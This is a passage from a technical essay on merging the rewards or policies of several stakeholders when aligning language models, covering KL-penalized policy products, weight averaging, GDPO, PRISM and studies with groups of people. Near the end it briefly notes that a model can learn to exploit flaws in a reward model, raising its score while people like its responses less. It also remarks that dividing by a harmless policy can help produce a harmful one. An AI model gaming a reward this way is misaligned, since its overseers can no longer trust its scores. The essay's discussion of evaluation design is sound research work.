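Now give Ann's reward a weight of w and Bo's a weight of 1 − w. Raise each person's best policy to that weight and multiply. Leaving out the two Zs, which affect only the final rescaling, this gives

[ref × e^(r_Ann/β)]^w × [ref × e^(r_Bo/β)]^(1−w) = ref × e^((w × r_Ann + (1−w) × r_Bo)/β).

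The two powers of ref combine into one because the weights add up to 1. After rescaling, the right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. The same steps work for any number of stakeholders. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use the identity to let people change the weights after training without optimizing a new policy each time.

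The identity holds because a policy trained with a KL penalty encodes its owner's rewards. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z. Anyone who has Ann's policy, the reference model and β can therefore calculate how much more she likes one response than another. They can't recover the zero point of her scale, because Z is unknown. The zero point doesn't affect which policy maximizes a weighted sum of rewards, but it can affect which one maximizes the product of Ann's and Bo's expected rewards, so their trained policies aren't enough to maximize that product.

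### Ann and Bo with a KL penalty

Suppose C is worth 0.7 to each person, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives A, B and C a third each.

| Policy | A | B | C | Ann's expected reward | Bo's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized for Ann | 95.3% | 0.004% | 4.7% | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Optimized for Bo | 0.004% | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Even mixture of the two | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.7% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
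| Product with equal weights | 10.7% | 10.7% | 78.7% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Optimized for the average reward | 10.7% | 10.7% | 78.7% | 0.66 | 0.66 |

C is unlikely under both separate policies, but Ann's policy almost never picks B and Bo's almost never picks A. With equal weights, the product scores each option by the square root of its two probabilities multiplied together. The score is about 0.047 for C and 0.006 for A or B, so C ends up about seven times as likely as either. The mixture averages the probabilities, so it can't pick C more often than the separate policies do.

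*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the product as seeking consensus and the mixture as seeking coverage. Both minimize a weighted average of KL divergences between the combined policy and the separate ones, but in opposite directions. The product minimizes KL(combined ‖ separate), which is large if the combined policy often gives a response that one of the separate policies almost never gives. The mixture minimizes KL(separate ‖ combined), which is large if the combined policy almost never gives a response that one of the separate policies often gives.

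The product doesn't always give people more reward than the mixture. If C is worth only 0.4, each person expects 0.48 from the product, which gives C 16% of the time, and 0.50 from the mixture, which almost never gives C. The product is still the best policy for the average reward minus the penalty, scoring 0.476 against the mixture's 0.461, because it stays closer to the reference model. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) show in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* that any other policy falls short on this measure by exactly β times its KL divergence from the product. At c = 0.7, the mixture falls short by 0.13.

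### Weakening the penalty

As β approaches zero, the product and the mixture move in opposite directions. With c at 0.7 and the same reference model:

| β | C under the mixture | C under the product | Expected reward, mixture | Expected reward, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 79% | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 96% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | 0.50 | 0.70 |

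The order of merging hardly matters when a strong penalty keeps every policy near the reference model. It matters a great deal when the penalty is weak, and the identity then depends on tiny probabilities. At β = 0.01, Ann's policy gives C less than once in ten trillion responses. The product is still correct in theory, but no training run could teach a model such a probability accurately.

At β = 0, the best policy for each person no longer carries information about how they value the options below their favorite. Shi and colleagues give an example with two possible compromises, C and D. Ann's favorite option, A, is worth 1 to her and −1 to Bo, and Bo's favorite, B, is worth 1 to him and −1 to Ann. Either C is worth 1/2 to both people and D is worth nothing, or the other way around. In both cases, Ann's best policy always gives A and Bo's always gives B. A method that uses only the finished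 policies must therefore do the same thing in both cases, so it can't always choose the good compromise. Shi and colleagues prove that, for any such method, the loss can be arbitrarily large if the rewards are large enough.

### Weights, reference models and penalty strengths

If the weights don't add up to 1, multiplying the policies raises the reference model to the wrong power. Suppose developers want to maximize the sum of Ann's and Bo's rewards instead of the average, and multiply the two policies with a weight of 1 each. The result contains the reference model's probabilities squared, so a response that the reference model gives ten times as often as another starts with a hundredfold advantage. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) corrects this by multiplying by the reference model raised to 1 minus the sum of the weights, which here means dividing by it once.

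Weights can also be negative, because dividing by a policy is the same as subtracting its reward. Liang, Zhong and colleagues use this to steer away from failures, training one policy toward responses that do badly on any of the rewards and then dividing by it, with weights that still add up to 1. Dividing by a policy trained to be harmless can likewise help produce a harmful one.

The separate policies must also start from the same reference model. Suppose Ann's policy starts from the uniform model, but Bo's starts from one that gives C only 0.1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B. Their rewards haven't changed, yet the product of their policies now gives C 14% of the time instead of 79%. That product is the best policy for the average reward when the reference is a product of the two starting models. Developers who have both starting models can correct for this, but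 those who have only the finished policies can't tell whether C is rare in Bo's policy because he dislikes it or because his starting model seldom produced it.

If the penalty strengths differ, equal weights don't count people's rewards equally. With β at 0.1 for Ann and 0.05 for Bo, an equally weighted product counts Bo's reward twice as much as Ann's. It gives C 62% of the time, B 38% and A only 0.25%, so Ann's expected reward is 0.44 and Bo's is 0.81. Weights of 2/3 for Ann and 1/3 for Bo would restore the balance. Halving Bo's β has the same effect on his policy as doubling his rewards, so a mismatch in β is equivalent to a mismatch in the scales on which the two people's rewards are measured.

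### Policies that are not fully optimized

The identity requires each policy to have the exact form ref × e^(r/β), up to rescaling, and small departures can change the merged policy a lot. In the example, Ann's best policy gives B about once in 23,000 responses. Suppose her training stops early, when her policy still gives B 1% of the time. This lowers her expected reward under her own policy by only about 0.01, so nobody is likely to notice. But when we multiply this policy by Bo's, the product gives B 65% of the time and C 31%, and Ann's expected reward falls from 0.66 to 0.26. The product is sensitive to how strongly each policy avoids the responses its owner dislikes, and training provides little evidence about responses the policy has almost stopped giving.

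Shi and colleagues prove that the product falls short of the best policy by at most 2e^K × L, with reward measured in units of β. Here L is the largest error in the logarithm of any response's probability, and K is a limit on how far the separate policies, both actual and ideal, are from the reference model, measured by KL(ref ‖ policy). This guarantee is useful when the policies stay close to the reference model. For Ann and Bo, K is about 3.3, so the limit is about 53 times L. Even if no probability is off by more than about 10%, the limit on the loss is roughly 0.5 in ordinary units of reward, which is too large to be useful when the rewards run from 0 to 1.

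Under some training methods, the best policy doesn't have the required form. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models, samples a group of responses and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that this leads to a different best policy. When each group has two responses, all that matters is which has the higher reward. Ann's policy would then be the same whether C was worth 0.7 or 0.4 to her, since she prefers A to C and C to B either way, and no way of combining it with Bo's could recover the difference. Vojnovic and Yun also find that GRPO's usual penalty acts like a KL divergence in the opposite direction. The best policy has the required form again if developers stop dividing by the standard deviation and use the ordinary KL penalty.

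Even when training is imperfect, every policy that gives the reference model's responses positive probability is exactly optimal for some reward, namely β log(policy/ref). Hamidieh and colleagues combine these implicit rewards instead of assuming that each policy perfectly maximizes the reward it was trained on. The product is then the best policy for the weighted sum of the implicit rewards. This result is weaker because the implicit rewards may not match what Ann and Bo want.

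### Multiplying whole responses or single tokens

The identity applies to the probabilities of complete responses. A language model writes one token at a time, and there are far too many possible responses to multiply and rescale all their probabilities. Developers therefore usually multiply the models' probabilities for each possible next token, rescale the results, choose a token and repeat.

Kurennoy and colleagues show with a small example that multiplying policies token by token can give a different result from multiplying their probabilities for whole responses. Two policies each write two tokens. Both choose 0 as the first token with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. After a 0, both choose evenly between two second tokens. After a 1, one policy gives the two second tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, the policy merged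 token by token starts with a 1 five times out of eight, because the two policies agree about the first token. Multiplying whole-response probabilities also takes the later disagreement into account, which multiplies the total for responses that start with 1 by 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6. Since 5/8 × 0.6 = 3/8, responses that start with 0 and with 1 are then equally likely.

The token-by-token method therefore favors openings that are likely under both policies, even if no continuation is likely under both. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, an early language model, which they prompted with "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They compared the two kinds of product on 200 completions. Multiplying token by token gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", who was both a physicist and an author. As a check, they prompted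 the model with "My favorite physicist and author is". The model's probabilities for this prompt had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-response product's probabilities and 0.09 with the token-by-token product's.

In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in systems that learn to move. Multiplying policies at each step overestimates future reward, because it assumes that the system can later get the best results for both rewards at once. They derived a correction that makes the result exact, but the system has to learn how much the policies will disagree from each point on.

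For language models, Kurennoy and colleagues study a method that generates several complete responses token by token and then chooses among them, favoring those on which the policies disagreed less during generation. In their example, generating a second response to choose from reduces the share of outputs that start with 1 from 62.5% to about 53%. However, the number of responses needed can grow exponentially with their length. Token-by-token multiplication may be good enough when the policies are similar, but this doesn't follow from the identity alone.

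### Other penalties

Shi and colleagues extend the identity to a family of penalties called f-divergences, which average some function f of the ratio π(y)/ref(y) over the reference model's responses. KL corresponds to f(x) = x log x. For a suitable f, the best policy satisfies

f′(π(y)/ref(y)) = r(y)/β − constant,

where f′ is the slope of f. Developers can therefore apply f′ to each policy's ratio, take the weighted average, and reverse the calculation to get the merged policy. For KL, f′ is a logarithm plus a constant, and averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying the policies. If the penalty is KL(ref ‖ π) instead, f′(x) = −1/x, so developers have to average the reciprocals of the ratios. The product is thus the right way to combine policies only for the ordinary KL penalty.

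By the same reasoning, a mixture can be right under the chi-squared penalty, f(x) = (x − 1)². Its slope is a straight line, so averaging the slopes is the same as averaging the probabilities. If β is large enough for every response to keep a positive probability, a mixture of the separate policies is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum. For Ann and Bo at c = 0.7, this holds when β is at least about 0.28, and both methods then give C at most 41% of the time. With a smaller β, Ann's policy drops B and no longer reflects how much she dislikes it. This cannot happen with Shi and colleagues' suitable penalties, because their slope has no finite value at zero, which keeps every probability positive.

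### Why averaging parameters can miss the best policy

Weight averaging takes less compute to run than a product, because it produces one model instead of several that must all run together. Its users want the best model for any weighted sum of rewards, but Shi and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty, sometimes no weighted average of the separately trained models' parameters gives that model, even when each separate model is perfect.

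Their counterexample is a tiny network that chooses among three responses. Each of three rewards gives 1 to a different response and 0 to the others, and β is 1. The network's score for a response is the product of two parameters, one in each layer. A model trained on the first reward has both of the first response's parameters at 1 and the rest at 0, and the other two models follow the same pattern. If we average the second and third models equally, the parameters for the second and third responses become 1/2, so each of those responses scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The best policy for the average of the two rewards needs scores of 1/2. No other weighted average of the three models gives the right scores either. Scaling up the averaged parameters would fix this case, but large networks have many layers that interact in more complicated ways.

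Averaging parameters can also fail for a reason that doesn't depend on the rewards. Language models contain pairs of matrices that affect the output only through their product. Reversing the sign of both leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but averaging the altered model with the original sets both matrices to zero. Two models that behave identically can therefore have a useless average. This shows that parameters can be a poor guide to behavior, but not that averaging usually fails, because models fine-tuned from the same reference model are unlikely to differ by an exact reversal.

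Weight averaging can also be exact in a limited sense. If the models differ only in the final linear layer, which computes the logits, averaging their parameters averages the logits, which is the same as multiplying the policies token by token.

### The ethics of a product

When the conditions hold, a product of policies has the same ethical strengths and weaknesses as a weighted sum of rewards. It finds good compromises, but it can act on spurious unanimity and depends on the scales of people's rewards. For example, if we triple Ann's rewards at c = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the product selects A 73% of the time and C 27%.

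Weights mean different things in a mixture and a product. Suppose Ann and Bo need the same kidney, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a reference model that favors neither, and β at 0.1. A mixture gives Ann the kidney about 60% of the time, since her weight is the chance that her preference decides the outcome. The product gives it to her 88% of the time, because her weight is how much her interest counts, and optimization favors the person whose interest counts more. As β approaches zero, her chance under the product approaches 100%.

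With equal weights, the product also inherits the weighted sum's indifference to Diamond's coin toss, so for every positive β it reproduces the reference model's odds of giving each person the kidney. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) points out more generally that the best policy under a KL penalty inherits the reference model's biases even when the reward is correct. These biases affect a mixture much less. If the reference model favors Ann nine times out of ten, an even mixture at β = 0.1 gives each person an almost exactly 50% chance of getting the kidney. Developers who use the product could cancel the bias by giving Ann a weight of about 0.39 and Bo 0.61, but they would need different weights for each prompt where the reference model had a different bias.

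## Fine-tuning experiments that compare the two orders

If developers could optimize every policy perfectly under the same KL penalty, a product of separate policies would equal the policy trained on merged rewards. In practice, training stops short of the best policy, and developers multiply the policies' probabilities one token at a time rather than over whole responses. Since 2023, researchers have been testing which order works better under these conditions.

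Most of their experiments merge criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of the values of different people. Criteria, unlike people, have no claim to fair treatment, so Diamond's argument for a fair chance doesn't apply. A single user may also care about every criterion and can say how much each should count. Experiments with criteria can show which order trains a better model, but not whether the people who share the model would accept the compromise.

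### Weight averaging and products of policies

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed averaging models' weights as a less compute-intensive substitute for merging rewards. They started from LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained one copy to summarize news articles with a reward for completeness and another with a reward for factual accuracy, then averaged the two copies' weights in different proportions. For comparison, they merged the two rewards in several proportions and trained a new model for each.

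The two frontiers had similar shapes. The researchers measured the area between each frontier and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Merged rewards did better on news articles (0.340 against 0.367), and weight averaging did slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). Weight averaging needed only two training runs for its whole frontier. But in some of the other tests, the rewards conflicted little. For tasks such as answering technical questions, all the reward models scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their makers had built them.

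Rame and colleagues expect averaging to work only when the models start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. *LEMUR* (2026) supports this caution with a test on a simulated running robot. It trained one policy for each of two artificial teachers. One teacher weighted two rewards 60–40 and the other 40–60, so they largely agreed. The policies also started from the same parameters, yet every average of the two earned poor returns.

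In 2024, Shi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to compare weight averaging with a product of policies. They trained separate assistants for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. When the three criteria had equal weights, the product's overall reward was 12.8% higher than weight averaging's. The product did worse than merged-reward training at balancing harmlessness against humor, but generally did better on Reddit summaries, where the rewards measured quality and faithfulness. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without first fitting a reward model. With DPO, the product did slightly worse than a method that merges the objectives before training.

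The product was more flexible than either alternative. Covering eleven sets of weights for two rewards takes two training runs with the product, compared with eleven for merged-reward training. The product also worked with some negative weights for which weight averaging produced meaningless text, and it could combine models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which weight averaging can't do because their parameters don't match.

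The best policy for merged rewards has the highest possible weighted reward minus KL penalty, so the product must have won on Reddit summaries either because merged-reward training fell short of that policy or because the product moved further from the reference model to earn more reward. Shi and colleagues couldn't rule out the second explanation, because their method always picks the highest-scoring token and so doesn't define the probabilities needed to calculate a KL distance. They offered sample responses as evidence that the product had not moved far.

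### Merging some of the rewards first

Developers can also train each model on a mixture of the rewards and then merge the models. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why this can help, using the example of a model with only two parameters, x and y. Suppose Ann's reward is −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)², which is highest at (1, 1), and Bo's is −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)², which is highest at (3, −1).

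| Method | Parameters | Average of Ann's and Bo's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two separately optimized models | (2, 0) | −3.500 |
| Average one model trained on a 60–40 mixture of rewards and one trained on a 40–60 mixture | (2, −0.58) | −2.601 |
| Optimize for the average reward | (2, −0.6) | −2.600 |

Bo's reward falls four times as fast as Ann's when y moves away from its best value, so a good compromise keeps y closer to Bo's choice. Averaging the separate models does not account for this difference. The models trained on mixtures already reflect it, so their average is nearly perfect.

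In the full method, each model is trained with most of the weight on one reward and some on the others. A user who wants an even balance gets an even average of the models, and one who wants a 60–40 balance gets the model trained for it. A second stage adjusts the merged model's token probabilities using models that predict future reward. In a test on summaries, Xie and colleagues found that this guidance worked poorly on one fixed model, because the trade-offs stayed within a narrow range no matter how strongly they applied it. Building a new starting model for each user's preference gave a wider and better frontier of trade-offs.

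*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit for models trained on example answers instead of rewards. In tests on two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, training each branch on a mixture weighted toward one objective gave the best average performance after merging. But when the objectives are mixed first, stakeholders can no longer keep their data or rewards private by training their own models and handing over only the results.

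The type of training also affects how well models merge. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, coding, following instructions, logic puzzles and ranking. They trained one set by reinforcement learning and another on example answers, then merged the models in pairs. One merging method, TIES, discards small parameter changes and resolves conflicts in direction before averaging. With TIES, the average score of the models trained by reinforcement learning fell from 72.2 to 67.1, or 7%. The average for the models trained on example answers fell from 65.1 to 49.9, or 23%. (The paper puts the second loss at 19% because it lists the starting average as 61.5, which doesn't match its five scores.) The same pattern held for two other reinforcement learning algorithms and for models of 3 and 24 billion parameters.

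Ren and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the size of the parameter changes. In mathematics, the overall change was 0.78 after reinforcement learning and 6.5 after training on examples. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own responses, which are already likely under its current parameters. Its updates also shrink as it improves.

Merging still lowered scores substantially in some cases. For example, plain averaging cut the puzzle score by 56%, even for models trained by reinforcement learning. The five tasks have different prompts, so the study doesn't test conflicts over the same response.

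### GDPO and the problem of adding rewards

Some of the apparent weakness of merged rewards comes from how developers add them. GRPO normalizes each response's reward by the average and spread of its group. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them first and then normalize the total.

*GDPO* (2026) shows that this discards useful information. Suppose rewards for correctness and format are each 0 or 1, and each group has two responses. In the first group, one response earns both points and the other earns neither, so the totals are 2 and 0. In the second, one response earns only the format point and the other earns nothing, so the totals are 1 and 0. Normalization converts both pairs of totals to +1 and −1, so training reinforces a correct, well-formatted response no more than one that is only well formatted.

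GDPO normalizes each reward separately, adds the results, and then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts. Before rescaling, the first group now scores +2 and −2, while the second still scores +1 and −1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover GDPO, calls the problem that GDPO solves "reward collapse". In tests of calling software tools, models trained with GDPO learned both correctness and format better than models trained with GRPO.

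Separate normalization also prevents a criterion from gaining influence just because its scores vary more. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Swiss-Knife* that when a system ranks candidate responses by a weighted sum of raw scores, each criterion's influence is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores.

This is the best reply in defense of merging rewards, because it removes two defects without training separate policies. But normalization may be a poor way to combine real people's values. Suppose Ann's rewards vary by 10 points across the answers to a medical question and by 0.1 across the answers to a greeting. After normalization, her slight preference between greetings has as much influence as her strong preference about medical advice. Relative utilitarianism has the same drawback when it rescales people's utilities over the options currently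 available.

*SMOPD* (2026) describes two other ways to improve merged-reward training. One adjusts the reward weights according to the size of each reward's effect on the parameters, and the other according to how quickly the model is learning each objective.

### PRISM: separate policies trained together

Liang and colleagues argue that normalization is not enough. They say that if developers still add the rewards before each update, the rewards interfere with each other in the same parameters, and the model does worse on every reward. They call this loss the multi-reward alignment tax. In July 2026 they proposed PRISM, which trains one positive policy for each reward and one negative policy to produce responses that fail on at least one reward. PRISM generates each token from a weighted product of the positive policies, divided by the negative policy.

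All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects the policy. Training a positive policy changes both its prefix and the shared model, so the rewards can still interfere with one another. Training the negative policy changes only its prefix.

PRISM also generates its training responses from the combined policy, which becomes the reference model for the next round. Each positive policy therefore trains on responses that already reflect a compromise. If Ann's and Bo's policies were trained this way, both would train on C whenever the combined policy produced it. PRISM merges policies repeatedly during optimization, whereas the coin toss between finished policies merges them only at the end.

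PRISM's target is still essentially a weighted sum of rewards, minus a KL penalty and a shared penalty for failing on any one reward. It therefore relies on the same idea of fairness as merged-reward training, and its results show whether it optimizes a similar target more effectively. A merged-reward method could include the same shared penalty, but none of the three baselines (GDPO, GRPO with summed rewards and GRPO with multiplied rewards) did.

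For science questions, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for placing the reasoning and answer inside the required tags. The researchers tested a small DeepSeek model and two Qwen models from Alibaba, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. ScienceQA is a set of school science questions, and GPQA has graduate-level ones. The table gives percentages:

| Model | Method | ScienceQA format | ScienceQA accuracy | GPQA format | GPQA accuracy |
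|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | GDPO | 80.4 | 67.9 | 26.3 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | PRISM | 95.3 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 99.9 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PRISM | 99.5 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 99.8 | 82.8 | 85.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PRISM | 99.0 | 84.1 | 88.2 | 31.9 |

Liang and colleagues report overall gains of 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points over the best baseline for the three models. Better formatting accounts for much of these gains. The overall score averages the percentages of responses with the right format, with the right answer, and with both, so format affects two of the three. On the DeepSeek model, PRISM's format score on GPQA was 55 points higher than GDPO's, but its accuracy was less than 5 points higher.

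The 8.0-point gain also appears to contain an arithmetic error. It relies on a GPQA average of 58.45 for PRISM, but the three percentages behind that figure average 47.62. Using 47.62 instead, the gain is about 2.6 points. On the 3-billion-parameter model, every method reduced GPQA accuracy, which was 33.9% before training.

The results were closer on tool use. On a benchmark that tests whether a model calls the right tool with the right details, PRISM produced the correct format 95.2% of the time, against 93.8% for GDPO. GDPO was slightly ahead under a strict test of the tool calls, 36.4% to 36.2%. When the researchers ignored formatting mistakes, PRISM led 53.5% to 52.1%. That lead came from one of the benchmark's three categories, and GDPO was marginally better on the other two.

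The test of helpfulness and safety is closer to a conflict of values. PRISM scored higher on both criteria in all three sets of prompts. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it scored 3.17 for usefulness and 3.65 for harmlessness, while the best baseline scored 3.03 and 3.49. The average of the two scores improved least, from 5.57 to 5.61, on PKU-SafeRLHF, which includes harmful requests. Helpfulness and safety probably conflict most on such requests, so PRISM's advantage may have little to do with resolving conflict.

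The researchers also removed parts of PRISM to see which ones mattered. With tool use on the 3-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Version | Correct format | Strict accuracy | Accuracy ignoring format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 95.2% | 36.2% | 53.5% |
| One positive policy for all rewards | 94.0% | 34.4% | 52.6% |
| No negative policy | 94.9% | 34.8% | 52.8% |
| Each policy trained on its own responses | 94.8% | 34.6% | 52.5% |
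| GDPO | 93.8% | 36.4% | 52.1% |

Each part of PRISM helps a little. Without training on the combined policy's responses, PRISM is closer to a method that merges finished policies, and its lead over GDPO in accuracy, ignoring format, shrinks to less than half a point. Using separate positive policies adds about one point on the same measure. These differences are small enough that repeated runs would be useful.

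When the researchers added format and length rewards to the correctness reward for tool use, PRISM's accuracy stayed nearly the same, while accuracy under GDPO fell. GRPO with summed rewards kept its accuracy but learned format and length less well. Differences in scale may explain part of this, since the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the other two ran from 0 to 1, so correctness could dominate a simple sum.

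The comparison with GDPO may have another flaw. The formula Liang and colleagues give for GDPO makes the final adjustment within each group of responses instead of across the batch. If they trained the baseline this way, the two groups in the earlier example would again score the same, and the test would understate GDPO's performance.

PRISM has a clearer advantage for users who want to change the weights after training. In one example, a user asks to buy two tickets for a film. The model calls the purchase tool when correctness has the largest weight, but looks up the film's showtimes when format or length has the largest weight. These changes require no retraining, whereas ordinary merged-reward training fixes the weights in advance.

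### Comparing a product with training on the combined reward

Hamidieh and colleagues compared the two orders more directly. Their method, PoEM, trains a separate policy on each reward and then multiplies the policies together. They checked whether the product matched a policy trained on the combined reward. Most of the tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

In one test, researchers trained one policy on a reward for solving mathematics problems correctly and another on a reward based on response length. They also trained three policies on different weighted sums of these rewards. Products of the first two policies came within 1.3 percentage points of the weighted-sum policies' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length. The best single policy differed from them by as much as 10 percentage points or 88 tokens.

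The researchers then combined between 2 and 16 rewards for features such as formality, readability and varied vocabulary. At first, the products were too weak. GRPO and DPO, as used here, discard the scale of the reward, so a policy trained on a combined reward moves about as far from the reference model as a policy trained on one reward, but many of the changes cancel out in a product of unrelated policies. The researchers corrected for this by strengthening the product, which has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. The products then achieved 83% to 100% of the typical gain in reward from training on the combined reward. When the rewards came from trained reward models, products achieved 78% to 108% with no correction.

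Policies can earn similar rewards but behave differently. For policies trained with GRPO, all 32 products were closer in KL distance to the merged-reward policy than the reference model was. With DPO, only 13 of 32 were closer, although the products earned similar rewards. GRPO trains a model on responses it generates during training, while DPO used a fixed set. The researchers suggest this difference may explain why products of DPO policies fail to reproduce the merged policy's behavior.

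They also tried to predict policies for rewards that no existing policy had been trained on. They first measured how much of the variation in the new reward the existing policies could explain. They counted a prediction as a failure if it achieved less than half the gain from training and was no closer to the trained policy than the reference model was. Only 3 of 23 predictions failed when the existing policies explained the reward relatively well, compared with 15 of 27 otherwise. Developers might use the same measure to check whether their existing policies could serve a new stakeholder.

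PoEM provides good evidence that the order can matter little when the policies share a reference model and a KL penalty. It cannot show that merging policies is better than merging rewards, because Hamidieh and colleagues judge each merged policy by how well it imitates a model trained on the merged rewards. All the rewards are automated, and the models are much smaller than those in public chatbots.

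### Experiments with groups of people

Few studies start from the values of different people. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to gender-related prompts. The participants rated each response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Raters gave different scores to the same response in about 85% of cases.

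The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. These differences are small compared with the 0.242 reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's ratings. People within each group also disagreed a lot, so a model trained for a group may represent many of its members poorly.

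The way the researchers combined ratings had a larger effect:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Using every rating provides more training examples, which could explain part of its advantage over using the majority rating. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per response, and it worked almost as well as using every rating. Averaging also beat majority voting, which suggests that merging people's judgments before training can work well if it preserves how strongly they feel.

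In this study, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.243 when the researchers trained only on toxicity ratings, but by 0.159 when they also trained on ratings of emotional awareness. Emotional awareness improved about as much whether they trained on that criterion alone or on both. This supports the claim that merged objectives can interfere with each other, though the researchers did not test whether merging the two specialized models would have worked better.

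Ali and colleagues also did not merge the models they had trained for different groups, so their study can't be used to compare the two orders for combining different groups' values. They used a single language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score every model. A lower toxicity score doesn't show that conservatives or liberals would prefer the response. To find out, the researchers would have to ask members of each group to compare the models.

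In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) merged group-specific rewards before optimization. They used survey questions on politics, religion and other subjects, and treated countries or US demographic groups as stakeholders. In the main task, a model had to state what share of people would choose each answer. Each group's reward was higher when the model's stated shares were closer to that group's distribution of answers. A separate model estimated these distributions because many groups had not answered every question.

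During training, APPA keeps a running average of each group's reward and gives more weight to groups with lower averages. A group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, APPA switches to a plain average. Because the weights depend on each group's average reward across many questions, the method resembles optimizing a welfare function of expected returns that gives extra weight to the worst-off group.

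The researchers compared APPA with a plain average of the rewards and with a rule based only on the worst-off group, using three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. APPA raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28% compared with the plain average. On the international survey, it had both the highest average score and the highest minimum for all three models. For example, Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.861 across countries, and its lowest country score was 0.843.

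There were exceptions on the US survey. With the smallest model, the rule for the worst-off group had a higher average than APPA (0.823 against 0.780). When Llama-3.2-3B had to rank the answers, that rule did slightly better than APPA for the worst-off group (0.294 against 0.285) but had a lower average (0.434 against 0.499).

On the international survey, APPA produced a higher average score than plain averaging of rewards and a higher minimum score than a rule for the worst-off group. This is better than theory would predict, because each rule should score highest on its own measure if training always finds the best policy. APPA's changing weights are probably making training more effective as well as fairer. Srewa and colleagues did not train separate policies and merge them, so their study supports one way of merging rewards but does not show that it is better than merging policies.

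### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair comparison would count computation during both training and use. If stakeholders have agreed on one set of weights, merged-reward training needs one run, while separate training needs one per reward. If developers need many sets of weights, separate training takes less computation, though a product takes more to run. With three rewards, PRISM came close to its best performance after about 3,000 training steps, while other methods needed more than 6,000. But it runs four policies at each step, so it may use more computation in total. Responses took only slightly longer than with a single policy (2.12 seconds against 2.01) because the policies ran in parallel.

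The methods should also have the same KL distance from the reference model. As in Ann and Bo's case, a weaker penalty can raise expected rewards under either order. If researchers changed β for only one method, they could mistake the effect of a weaker penalty for an effect of the order. Liang and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty in their test of helpfulness and safety, and their tables give the methods' scores but not their KL distances.

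Equal weights are hard to define because rewards differ in scale and the same weights can have different effects in a sum, a product and an average of parameters. Researchers can avoid relying on one arbitrary setting by trying many weights for each method and comparing the resulting frontiers, as Rame et al. and Shi et al. did. If one method gives every stakeholder a higher reward at the same compute and KL distance, its advantage doesn't depend on how the researchers scaled the rewards.

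Finally, researchers should judge the results by rewards they did not use in training. A model can learn to exploit flaws in a reward model, which raises its score even if people like its responses less. In PRISM's helpfulness and safety test, the same two models provided the rewards for both training and evaluation. Researchers combining criteria like these could evaluate the results with reward models built from different data. If they are combining stakeholders' values, they could leave some members of each group out of the training data, show them responses from both methods without saying which method produced which, and report each group's preferences separately.

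## Training specialists separately and distilling them into one model

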